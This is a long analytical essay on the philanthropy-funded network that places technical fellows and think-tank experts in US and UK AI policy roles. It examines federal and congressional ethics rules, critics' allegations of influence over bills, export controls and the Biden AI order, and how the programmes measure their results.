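The agency can pay all, some or none of the cost. In the best-documented case in the AI field, Jason Matheny used the Act to bring Benjamin Buchanan from CSET, a Georgetown think tank, into the Biden White House to work on AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it every month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, so taxpayers paid for his time in government.

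A Horizon fellowship fits the Act less well. The regulations require the person to have first worked for the nonprofit for at least 90 days in a career position. Horizon's salary starts with the placement, so an engineer who went straight to an agency would not meet the 90-day requirement, and a one-year fellowship is not obviously a career position either. OPM's guidance, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, also tells agencies to guarantee the person's right to return to her old job or a comparable one. It discourages them from offering her a permanent post or using the Act to help people change careers, which is the fellowship's purpose.

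Horizon may have a way of meeting these conditions, or it may place its agency fellows under some other legal authority. The signed agreements, which agencies must keep, would show which it is. Central records would not help much, because the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that OPM lacked complete data and did not know how often agencies used the programme.

People who serve under the Act take on most of the ethical duties of a federal employee. The U.S. Code applies the criminal conflict-of-interest laws to them, including the ban on outside pay for government work. That ban must leave room for their ordinary salary, since the Act expects the home employer to go on paying it. Someone on loan has less authority than someone with a temporary federal appointment. According to *Overview of the Intergovernmental Personnel Act*, published by the American Bar Association, people on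 loan can only advise, and cannot sign documents or issue policy.

The main conflict-of-interest rule bars a fellow from any matter in which she, her close family or her organisation has a financial interest. A Horizon fellow's organisation is Horizon, which has few financial interests in AI rules. The rule does not obviously cover the interests of Horizon's donors, such as Moskovitz and Tuna's stake in Anthropic.

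### The rules in Congress

A donor-funded engineer in a Senate office is subject to the Senate's ethics rules. The House has separate rules that require much less disclosure.

The House has banned "unofficial office accounts", or private money for official work, since 1977, when a commission concluded that private parties should not pay for the House's business. The ethics committee at the time extended the ban to free labour, but made an exception for fellowships and similar programmes. These must mainly benefit the participant's education and must not give special interests an undue advantage.

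The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) still uses this test. It defines a fellow as someone in an established mid-career education programme who still receives her usual pay from a sponsoring employer. An engineer who has left her company and draws a new salary from Horizon does not fit that definition well. She is closer to one of the committee's examples, a visiting fellow from abroad who lives on a stipend from an educational programme. The committee would allow the placement in that example.

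The educational test is also awkward for Horizon, which advertises that its fellows benefit offices by bringing technical understanding to institutions that lack it. A defender can answer that a first job in policy, after ten weeks of classes, is an education for an engineer, and that good apprentices are useful to their employers while they learn. I think this defence is reasonable for a first year, but weaker for a second, and weaker still for a senior fellow with twelve years' experience whom Horizon expects to lead a team's work.

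The manual prohibits duties that would bring any direct or indirect benefit, other than what the fellow learns, to the sponsor or anyone else with whom the fellow is affiliated. In one of its examples, a drug company pays one of its scientists to spend a year with the Science Committee. The committee may accept her, provided she does not work on legislation that directly benefits the company. A fellow from an AI company on the same terms would have to avoid bills that helped her employer. Horizon, however, takes no policy positions and sells nothing, so it is hard to think of a bill that would benefit it. The manual does not specify whether a fellow is "affiliated" with her sponsor's donors.

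The Senate's disclosure rules are more detailed. Under the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, a fellow who works full-time for more than ninety days in a year must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct as an employee would. If an outside body pays her for more than four weeks' work, her supervisor must report the payer and the amount to the Ethics Committee when she starts, at the end of each quarter and when she leaves. The engineer's supervisor would report Horizon as the payer, but the form does not require the source of Horizon's money.

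Higher-paid fellows must also disclose their own finances. Senate Ethics Committee guidance (2021) put the threshold at $132,552 for that year, including outside pay. A senior Horizon fellow would have been well over it, and an ordinary fellow earning $130,000 just under it.

Signing the code brings other duties. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Conflicts of Interest* summarises a rule requiring committee staff to sell substantial holdings that their committee's work could directly affect, unless they get written permission to keep them. A former AI company employee who joined the Commerce Committee with shares in her old firm would be subject to this rule. It would not apply if she worked in a senator's personal office, although she still could not use her position to advance legislation mainly intended to enrich herself.

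| | Agency, under the 1970 Act | Senate office | House office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for outside pay | Signed agreement with the employer | Senate rules and a signed promise to follow the code | Exception for educational programmes |
| Who learns the payer | The agency | The Ethics Committee, every quarter | The office, if the sponsor confirms it in writing |
| Central record of the salary | None that is complete | Yes | None |
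| Main limit on the work | No matters in which the employer has a financial interest | No use of the post for one's own financial gain | No duties that benefit the sponsor |

The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told a committee on modernising Congress that the House kept no records of fellows and should adopt the Senate's disclosure requirements.

Neither chamber enforces its rules closely. *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* identifies fellows who worked on issues directly related to the private bodies that paid them. The House committee acknowledges that it technically cannot enforce House rules against people who are not House employees, so it recommends that offices get fellows to promise good conduct. It has instead enforced them against members, one of whom admitted that his former chief of staff had continued to manage his schedule and advise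 him for eighteen months after resigning. The manual's cases of this kind involve volunteers and informal advisers, not fellows from established programmes.

### Outside Washington

Longterm Wiki also reports that Horizon is expanding into state-level fellowships, starting with Texas. If Horizon pays for them from its general funds, the same donors would support both its state and Washington work. The 1970 Act covers only exchanges with federal agencies and the congressional rules apply only to Congress, so Texas's own ethics rules would apply instead.

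In Europe, fellows more often do research or work at a think tank and then apply for a government job in the ordinary way. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation that began at Oxford, runs fellowships of about three months in which people write policy research under supervision. Good Ventures is one of its funders. The Talos Network in Brussels is closer to Horizon's model, combining an online course on European AI policy with paid placements, mainly at think tanks. Open Philanthropy has helped fund it.

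These programmes can lead to jobs at a small group of official bodies. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the British government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation does similar work in the US Commerce Department, and the EU AI Office enforces European rules for the most capable models. All three pay their staff from public funds, so a former GovAI or Talos fellow who gets a job at one of them stops depending on a donor's money. The donor's part in her career also becomes harder to trace, since a form that lists only her current sources of income would not show who paid for her training.

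There is little firm evidence on how many people have made that move. Politico wrote in 2023 that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI, but gave no count. Horizon's lists of hosts are little help for the American body. They include the Commerce Department, but the one Commerce placement that the Examiner describes was at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls.

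## What have critics alleged since 2023, and how well do the allegations hold up?

Much of the public criticism of the pipeline goes back to an October 2023 Politico article by Brendan Bordelon, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Later critics have mostly repeated his findings or added to them. Bordelon identified more than a dozen fellows whose salaries traced back to Open Philanthropy. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the majority leader's top three lieutenants on AI legislation, each had a fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently announced a plan to license companies that build advanced AI. Blumenthal's fellow had worked at OpenAI immediately before joining his office. Others worked, or had worked, for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security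 and State.

The offices that answered Bordelon did not dispute the placements. His account of what the fellows did there is weaker. He wrote that they "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills", citing an Open Philanthropy web page and photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI. The web page listed drafting legislation and educating members of Congress among a fellow's tasks, and the photographs showed at least two fellows in the room. But congressional aides routinely draft legislation, and attending a meeting is evidence of access, not control. Bordelon quoted academics, ethics specialists and spokespeople, but none of the fellows, who knew the most about the work.

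His later stories make the network look smaller. In *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* (2024), he reported that two nonprofits with money from tech billionaires, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, had registered their first lobbyists in late 2023 and had each spent close to $100,000 in the last three months of that year. For comparison, Public Citizen, in *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, counted 2,136 people who lobbied on AI-related issues in 2023.

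By mid-2024 Bordelon was reporting that the other side was winning. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta that also included the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Representative Ted Lieu, who had called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI a year earlier, now wanted to know the specific threat before legislating. Jay Obernolte, who chaired the House task force on AI, called licensing "the wrong path". Young, one of the senators with a Horizon fellow, said that people grew more comfortable with the government's existing measures as they learned more about the models.

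### The British version

Politico also covered Britain in 2023, in Laurie Clarke's *How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans*. The Citizens (2023), a journalistic nonprofit, then investigated the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government team that became the UK AI Security Institute. Byline Times published the findings in *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023). The article reported that David Krueger, one of the taskforce's two listed "expert researchers", had helped a Montreal research institute get $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy and had himself received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies. Another member, Paul Christiano, had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. The taskforce was working with Christiano's own research organisation, which Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy advised.

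These links are specific, and the ministry did not respond to The Citizens' questions about conflicts of interest. But the investigation also found commercial ties unrelated to effective altruism, such as investments by two founders of the AI company DeepMind in a firm co-founded by the taskforce's vice-chair. It did not identify a decision that any of these people changed. The government had also set up the taskforce specifically to work on the most advanced models, so it would naturally recruit from the small group of researchers who already studied them, many of whom Open Philanthropy had funded. The membership list alone does not establish whether the researchers set the taskforce's agenda or were recruited because of it.

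### Two complaints that point in opposite directions

Critics on the left and right often cite the same grants and job placements but disagree about what is wrong with them.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, want more regulation of the systems already in use. They argue that the focus on catastrophic risk takes needed attention away from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would protect the largest companies from competition. Both were among Bordelon's main sources, and civil society groups have since made similar arguments.

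The political right and parts of the industry, which mostly want less regulation, accuse the network of exaggerating the danger of AI to win rules and export controls. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made the best-known version of this accusation in November 2025. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex". He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with extinction risk and traced much of their money to Moskovitz, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin and the FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried. Open Philanthropy replied that AI has enormous potential as well as unprecedented risks, a view it said leaders across the political spectrum shared.

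The funding Sacks describes is real. Weiss-Blatt calls Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest donor, and the $580 million it had given to AI safety by 2025 would be somewhat over half of her total, if the two figures cover the same kinds of grants. Sacks had much less evidence that the money changed public opinion. He pointed to a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweigh its harms, but the two countries differ in many ways besides Moskovitz's grants. He would need to show that American opinion moved after the money arrived, and that it moved most among people the grantees reached. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, raised a better objection, which is that most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the fears the donors paid to spread.

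Senator Ted Cruz made the accusation before Sacks did, but he attributed a different aim to the network. In a November 2024 letter to the attorney general, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he argued that GovAI, the British research organisation, should register as a foreign agent. He listed its comments on federal AI policy, its appearance at a Senate forum and its staff's meetings with policymakers. He also complained that it used "unemployment" and "inequality" to justify regulation and seemed to focus on left-wing social policy. GovAI told Reuters that it was aware of his request. The letter did not mention GovAI's funding from Good Ventures.

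Cruz believed the network uses inequality and bias as pretexts for regulation, while Raji believed it ignores them, so they cannot both be right. Raji's description is closer to the donors' own, since Tuna has said that her organisation concentrates on the dangers of increasingly capable systems. Cruz seems to have treated everyone who used the word "safety" as a single group.

The attacks intensified in September 2026. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to strong-arm the military. The same month, *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) covered a campaign against Dario Amodei. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), from Foundation for Freedom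 Online, a group that campaigns against online censorship, extended the criticism to RAND and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It compared AI safety experts to the people who used to police misinformation on social media. These attacks focused more on Anthropic and the movement's ideas than on fellowships, and they produced little new evidence about the pipeline.

The Trump administration has also undercut the claim that the network invented the danger. In May 2026 the White House was considering an order that would require government testing and approval before companies released new models, according to the advocacy group Encode. The president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the process to drug approval. Officials were reacting to models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which they feared could be used in cyberattacks. Fortune's *Trump's AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing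 many Biden-era policies* (2026) called this a "head-spinning policy pirouette". An administration hostile to effective altruism had, for its own reasons, arrived at much the same idea as the movement's grantees. It is hard to attribute this to the donors' propaganda, though it doesn't prove that every warning was sound, and fear of cyberattacks is very different from fear of extinction.

### Did fellows write or steer the bills?

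Blumenthal's licensing plan, which he announced with Senator Josh Hawley in September 2023, is the most obvious case to check. His office had a Horizon fellow working on AI. When Bordelon asked whether the fellow was helping with the plan, a spokesperson declined to say and replied that the senator makes his own decisions. The fellow was likely involved, since the plan was the office's main AI proposal and the fellow was its AI specialist, but that doesn't show that the fellow changed what the senator proposed.

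Congress was already hearing about licensing from several other sources. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged lawmakers to adopt it. Jason Matheny, the chief executive of RAND, recommended it to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, whose work Open Philanthropy had funded in 2020, also advocated it. Blumenthal could therefore have heard about licensing without a fellow, which weakens the allegation about fellows. But the allegation about think tanks is stronger, because Matheny and Scharre both worked for think tanks that took Open Philanthropy's money.

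The allegation about export controls concerns Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The bill would have given American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most powerful AI chips. The Washington Examiner pointed out that Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow, that many effective altruists favour restricting chip sales to China, and that during the fellowship his office and Senator Elizabeth Warren's had written joint letters about Nvidia's dealings in China. Banks's office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. Senators added the bill to their version of the annual defence act, but Congress left it out of the final act that December.

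That is an association, and a fairly weak one. Many people in Washington want tighter limits on chip sales to China for reasons unrelated to effective altruism, and Banks and Warren agree on little else. Some overlap would also occur by chance. The Examiner counted fifteen fellows in congressional offices. If they served in fifteen different offices, all among about sixty that do serious work on AI and chips, about a quarter of all bills on the subject would come from an office that has had a Horizon fellow, even if no fellow influenced anything. The figure of sixty is a guess, but the overlap is probably large because offices that care about technology are the ones that ask for technology fellows.

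The Examiner found better evidence in Horizon's profiles of its alumni. One fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee did work "supporting export controls", and another studied export controls at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them. So fellows did work on a policy that many effective altruists like. Horizon says the host offices alone decide what fellows do. A source close to the institute told the Examiner that some fellows are sceptical of export controls and have published essays against heavy regulation.

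Outsiders cannot tell from the available records whether fellows influenced bills. The Examiner used the Freedom of Information Act to get White House employment papers about Benjamin Buchanan, the technology adviser who came from CSET, but that law does not cover Congress. A reporter who wanted to know who drafted a section of the GAIN AI Act would need drafts from someone in the office or an account from a former fellow. No critic has produced either. It would also help to compare the bills of offices that had fellows with those of similar offices that wanted one and did not get one.

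### RAND and the Biden executive order

The evidence for influence is much stronger for RAND than for the fellows. On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations established by the founder of eBay. The proposal aimed to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems. Alstott wrote that he had already shared it with about forty congressional staffers from both parties. He said it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep the document, and his connection to it, off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email and said Alstott wanted the document kept private because it was not final.

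Alstott then testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023 about the risks of advanced AI, especially those involving biological weapons. Senator Mitt Romney said afterwards that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

President Biden signed his executive order on AI six weeks later. Section 4 required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models, including safety test results, and about large computing clusters, according to a chart by the law firm Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck. The Examiner reported that Matheny told colleagues at an internal meeting in October, just before the signing, that RAND's analyses had "informed" an executive action expected the following week.

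In September 2024, Cruz summarised Bordelon's *Think Tank Tied to Tech Billionaires Played Key Role in Biden's AI Order* (December 2023) in a letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. Cruz wrote that a RAND spokesperson had described the think tank's contribution to the order as initial recommendations for some provisions. Bordelon had reported a larger role, in which RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4. Cruz added that the order included all six policy recommendations from Alstott's testimony, citing both documents without matching them point by point.

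Nobody disputes that RAND helped with the order, but people disagree about how much. The order was much milder than Alstott's licensing proposal. Licensing would let the government stop a company from building a model, while a reporting rule only requires the company to tell the government that it is building one. If RAND largely wrote Section 4, either it had lowered its ambitions by the autumn or the White House had refused the stronger version. The drafts would show which, but they have not been published.

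The order is harder to connect to Open Philanthropy's money. The $5.5 million grant for RAND's work on AI risk came in April 2023, the same month as Alstott's email. But his proposal had already reached about forty staffers by 19 April, so he had probably started work on it before the new grant could have paid for much. He and Matheny had also worked together in the Biden White House, where they presumably made contacts and formed views about AI independently of the grant. Hiday said that the money had no bearing on RAND's recommendations. The Foundation for Freedom Online, which is critical of RAND, notes that more than half of RAND's funding comes from the federal government. That makes it hard to argue that RAND's survival depends on saying what Open Philanthropy wants.

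The grants may still have had a subtler effect. Open Philanthropy may have funded Alstott's and Matheny's work because it already agreed with them, and the money then gave them more staff and time to press their case without changing their views. The evidence fits this explanation better than the claim that donors dictated the order, but testing it would require knowing what RAND would have sent the White House without the grant.

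Cruz's letter also contains mistakes that make the network look more like an industry front than it is. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning OpenAI and Anthropic, although its money comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. He described $16 million in grants to RAND as funding for work on AI risk, while Politico had reported that $10 million of it was for biosecurity. He had confused donors with companies before. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* announced an inquiry into whether technology companies were paying AI staff at federal agencies, but its examples were Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, wealthy individuals whose former companies did not pay the salaries.

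Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, so whatever RAND achieved through Section 4 was in force for less than fifteen months.

### Did catastrophic risk crowd out other problems?

Venkatasubramanian told Bordelon there was a sense that "we get one shot" on technology before Congress stops paying attention. His argument is that if Congress uses that shot on extinction risk, it will not return to problems like bias in hiring software. *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, from the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the industry, makes a similar argument. It says that fears about existential risk became central in 2023 and often overshadowed the material harms of corporate AI, drawing attention away from new policy and from enforcing existing laws.

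Hiday, speaking for RAND, replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks at the same time as other effects of AI. A large think tank can do both, but this is harder for a senator's office with one or two people working on technology. A CSET spokesperson pointed out that some of its researchers work on the harms of existing systems.

There are signs that the two agendas can coexist. The catastrophic-risk side had more influence on the Biden order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, than on any other document. Yet besides its section on powerful models, the order has sections on workers, consumers, civil rights and privacy, and most of its eight guiding principles have little to do with catastrophe. Venkatasubramanian's side also had a good deal of influence over the order, or at least got much of what it had asked for.

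Neither side got much from Congress. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reported in 2024 that lawmakers and lobbyists credited the industry's campaign for the lack of progress on any bill to regulate AI. If catastrophic risk had displaced other problems, bills on catastrophic risk should have advanced while the others stalled, but licensing made no progress either. Industry lobbying is a simpler explanation for why Congress did nothing about bias, and it would also explain the inaction on extinction.

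This does not show that the critics were wrong about attention. Legislation comes only at the end of a long process, and staff time spent on licensing proposals in 2023 may have displaced other work. Civil rights groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Algorithmic Justice League, held a briefing on Capitol Hill that September with Senator Cory Booker, but Raji thought they were badly outmatched in money and organisation. She was probably right about the money. No one seems to have measured the effect on attention, though it would not be especially difficult. A researcher could use public transcripts to code each hearing on AI since about 2019 by the harms that witnesses discussed. This would show whether discussion of bias and privacy fell in absolute terms after 2022, or only as a share of a much larger total.

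A more modest version of the complaint is easier to defend. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates the effects of automated systems, takes long-term risks seriously but objects to focusing solely on artificial general intelligence. This is an argument about priorities, so the group can make it without showing that anyone blocked a bill.

### Did the rules favour the donors' companies?

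Raji argues that only a few companies could afford to comply with licensing. If a licence cost $10 million a year in audits, paperwork and security, a company with sales of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with sales of $100 million would spend 10%. The large company would also have fewer competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the closest ties to Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy, would be among the companies that benefited.

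Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, replied that the proposed rules applied only to the most advanced models. Levine said start-ups and independent researchers with less dangerous systems would pay nothing, so the rules would burden companies with vast resources and help everybody else.

Both arguments can be right because they concern different start-ups. A start-up that builds a modest product on an existing model would fall below the licensing threshold and gain slightly on the largest companies. One that wants to challenge Anthropic with its own frontier model would have to pay the whole cost of licensing before it had much revenue. Which effect matters more depends on how high the threshold is, how much the licence costs, and whether any potential challengers could afford the computing power but not the licence. There may be very few of these, since training a frontier model already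 costs far more than $10 million. No critic or defender has published an estimate.

Not all the companies have acted as if they expected to gain. In June 2023 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners", while Altman supported it. According to AI Now, Altman was lobbying against a minor safety provision within about fifteen months of telling Congress that regulation was essential. OpenAI and Anthropic have since moved further apart. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a CNBC report that OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz had given money to Leading the Future, a political group whose allies want a single national policy on AI. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports a gift from Amodei to a group that wants more safeguards.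 Moskovitz's ties to both companies did not lead them to the same position.

The incumbent-advantage argument now applies mainly to Anthropic. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) makes it from the right, arguing that the company needs AI to remain an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing very fast. The argument is plausible, and the amount Anthropic spends on politics suggests that it cares a great deal about regulation. But a company can benefit from a rule and also believe in it, and observers cannot separate the two motives when both lead it to support the same rule. A more informative test would be whether Anthropic and the think tanks that share its donors still supported a safety rule that would clearly cost the company money.

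Export controls are a second possible benefit, since they hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The Examiner reported in 2026 that Buchanan was one of the main designers of the limits on chip exports, and that in early 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep them. Anthropic's letter came after the policy, so it is evidence that the company liked the result, but not evidence of who asked for it. Buchanan said he answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The Examiner conceded that his ties to CSET did not mean donors had dictated his views, and that donors often support people who already agree with them.

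The government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 does not look like favouritism. According to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute at New York University, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government also restricted access to the company's Mythos and Fable models, but later lifted the limits. A federal judge found the designation unconstitutional, but a federal appeals court upheld a parallel one in September, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Because the administration dislikes the network, its decisions are weak evidence of what the network's members wanted in 2023. They do show that having friends in think tanks has not protected the company from the government.

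### Was the network hidden?

Venkatasubramanian told Bordelon that "it's all kind of hidden". A few days later, Lazzaro (2023) went further in the Fortune newsletter *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, writing that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". The newsletter summarized Bordelon's article, which does not use the word "covertly". The Examiner was still making the same point when it put "independent" in quotation marks in the headline of Crozier (2026), *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

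The basic facts were public, which makes a secret influence operation less likely. Horizon's website named its fellows, showed their photographs and described their backgrounds, which is where Bordelon learned that Blumenthal's fellow had come from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy published its grants to RAND and the fellowship's first class, and Cruz's staff cited its web pages in their letter to Matheny.

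Alstott asked people not to publish his licensing proposal, so the public could not debate a plan that about forty congressional staffers had seen. Many policy researchers circulate drafts privately, but usually to get comments before publication, and Alstott was well past that stage if he was promoting the idea on Capitol Hill.

Bordelon also found an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document that said the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. Horizon's description of the programme no longer includes the phrase about catastrophic risks, perhaps because the new organisation had different aims from its funder or because the phrase looked bad. Still, the people who chose the first class had at least considered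 an interest in catastrophic risk relevant, which is somewhat at odds with the later statement that nobody screens for beliefs about AI.

The allegation of secrecy is better supported for Horizon's funding than for its fellows. In 2023, a senator could learn from her fellow's profile that Horizon paid him, and a little searching would have shown her that Open Philanthropy had paid for Horizon's launch. By 2024, donor-advised funds supplied nearly all of Horizon's listed grants, so the same search would have led her only to the funds' sponsors.

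## What capacity did the money build that would not otherwise exist?

Defenders of the pipeline argue that government needed technical advice from people outside the AI companies, and that hardly anyone but the fellows and think tanks was supplying it. They can accept that both had some influence and still make this argument. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the country cannot rely only on companies to govern important technologies, and that government struggles to do its part because of "its lack of access to talent and independent expertise".

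The independence of this expertise matters because an aide can always get an explanation from the company that built the product. Travis Moore did this about ten years before the AI boom, when he was legislative director for Representative Henry Waxman and needed a position on a cybersecurity bill. Nobody in Congress could answer his questions, so he asked a big technology company, which he said made him "deeply uncomfortable" (Bordelon 2023, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*). Moore later founded TechCongress, a nonprofit that has sent technologists to congressional offices every year since 2016. *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (Kornberg and Kinsella 2023) cites a 2016 survey in which 81% of senior congressional staff called good nonpartisan expertise "very important" but only 24% were "very satisfied" with what they had.

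Alexander Berger argues that an agency has little reason to hire experts for a law that Congress has not passed. He told Smith that philanthropy can therefore build technical expertise "before the government is ready to regulate", and that regulators can hire the same people later. His main example is the political response to ChatGPT, which he thought would have been slower without his grantees. He wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) that Open Philanthropy had supported researchers and policy experts on AI risk since 2015, so they were ready when the subject began to draw wide attention.

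Berger's claim that nobody else would have paid was not quite true in 2022, because the FTX Future Fund was supporting some of the same organisations and Open Philanthropy expected the fund to give away tens of billions of dollars eventually. After the fund collapsed, Berger saw little other philanthropic money for catastrophic risks from AI. His claim is therefore fairly strong for the field as a whole in 2023, though acting sooner is useful only if it produces results. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025), Berger conceded that politicians had less appetite for AI safety in 2024 and that the Senate's much-discussed AI forums of 2023 had achieved little.

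### What the programmes count

The Horizon Institute for Public Service wrote in a 2026 job advertisement that more than 80 fellows had taken full-time placements since 2022, and that it was training and placing 35 more that year, its largest class yet. In another advertisement, from January 2026, it put the number at "100+", which probably includes the 35. Horizon also claimed to have supported over 1,000 people through events, advising and headhunting, leading to "many dozens" of job changes. Those job changes probably account for the gap between Horizon's count of fellows and Longterm Wiki's total of 150. The 1,000 figure is much less informative because it can include people who attended one event.

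The best-known result from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, that 90% of its alumni work in policy or government, is based on a small number of people. Horizon wrote of "dozens of alumni" in its 2025 call for applicants, so a few people choosing different jobs would noticeably change the percentage. The 90% also includes jobs at think tanks.

TechCongress uses a narrower measure, the share of fellows who stay in Congress. Moore told Bordelon that two-thirds of its fellows would like to stay and just under a third are able to. The share who stay is close to the 35% of the first science fellows who stayed on as congressional staff in the 1970s. These figures don't contradict Horizon's, because Horizon counts a fellow who leaves a Senate office for a think tank as a success, while TechCongress counts that as a departure. The narrower measure is better for judging whether donors added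 to government's permanent staff, and Horizon could easily publish it.

Horizon's percentage also stayed above 90 in its 2026 call, which Binghamton University circulated. Federal agencies had lost a large share of their scientists over the previous year. Horizon's alumni may have escaped the cuts, or some may have moved to think tanks.

Other programmes in the pipeline report similar results. MATS, which trains technical AI safety researchers, began in 2019 with five fellows and a $250,000 grant and now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, according to Berger's 2026 letter. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. But it admits only 4% to 7% of applicants, so the people it admits were probably heading for the field already.

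### What the fellows and think tanks did

Zwetsloot's best example of useful work was unrelated to AI. One fellow in the first class helped run the Department of Health and Human Services' programme of free home COVID tests and masks, in a new office that he thought might otherwise have struggled to find staff. Others worked on technology infrastructure in Africa, Russian biotechnology research and equity audits of AI tools. Critics such as Deborah Raji say the network neglects work like these audits. Zwetsloot expected most of the benefits to be "more nebulous and long-term", mainly that policymakers would have someone to ask about new technology.

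The think tanks and research groups left more written evidence of their work. At CSET, Zwetsloot's workforce team studied how the United States, and government in particular, could get more AI scientists and engineers. GovAI wrote in its 2023 annual report that its researchers' paper on regulating the most advanced models had been cited in expert testimony to both chambers of Congress, and that its report on open-source models was the basis for a forthcoming OECD report. These citations are evidence that people in government read the work, but weaker evidence of neutral expertise, since the paper on advanced models made a case for regulating them, although it also discussed the drawbacks.

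Berger's strongest example may be the tests that governments use on AI models. Open Philanthropy spent roughly $25 million on projects to measure what AI agents can do. Berger reports that the US and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic already use some of the results to check whether models can help with cyberattacks or with creating a pandemic. Another grantee organised software engineers to design tests for the UK AI Security Institute. An agency can commission such tests itself but may wait months or years, and in this case the government got something it could use straight away.

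Berger also told Smith that the government institutes have had a hard time keeping staff, which he gave as a reason for philanthropy to step in. Poor retention is also a reason to doubt how much training more people will help. If engineers leave an institute because of its pay or working conditions, a larger supply of candidates will fill the vacancies only temporarily.

### What a fair test would need

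None of these results has a comparison group. Founders Pledge based its evaluation of Horizon on interviews with several fellows and with people in US policy. The fellows said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, but Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on their careers. The fellows are also likely to speak well of a programme that has just given them a year's salary and a new career.

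A fair test would compare applicants whom Horizon narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. Horizon could identify both groups by ranking applicants on their interviews and work tests. The two groups would be almost equally able and motivated, so any later difference between their careers would be mostly due to the fellowship.

The closest existing study covers four other American fellowships, none of them in technology policy. *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) used public career profiles to follow 2,141 fellows and unsuccessful finalists from 17 cohorts. It compared how each group's chance of working in government changed after the fellowship, to cancel out fixed differences between the groups. In the year after the fellowship ended, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to hold a government job. The gap shrank over time but was still significant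 eight years after the fellowship began.

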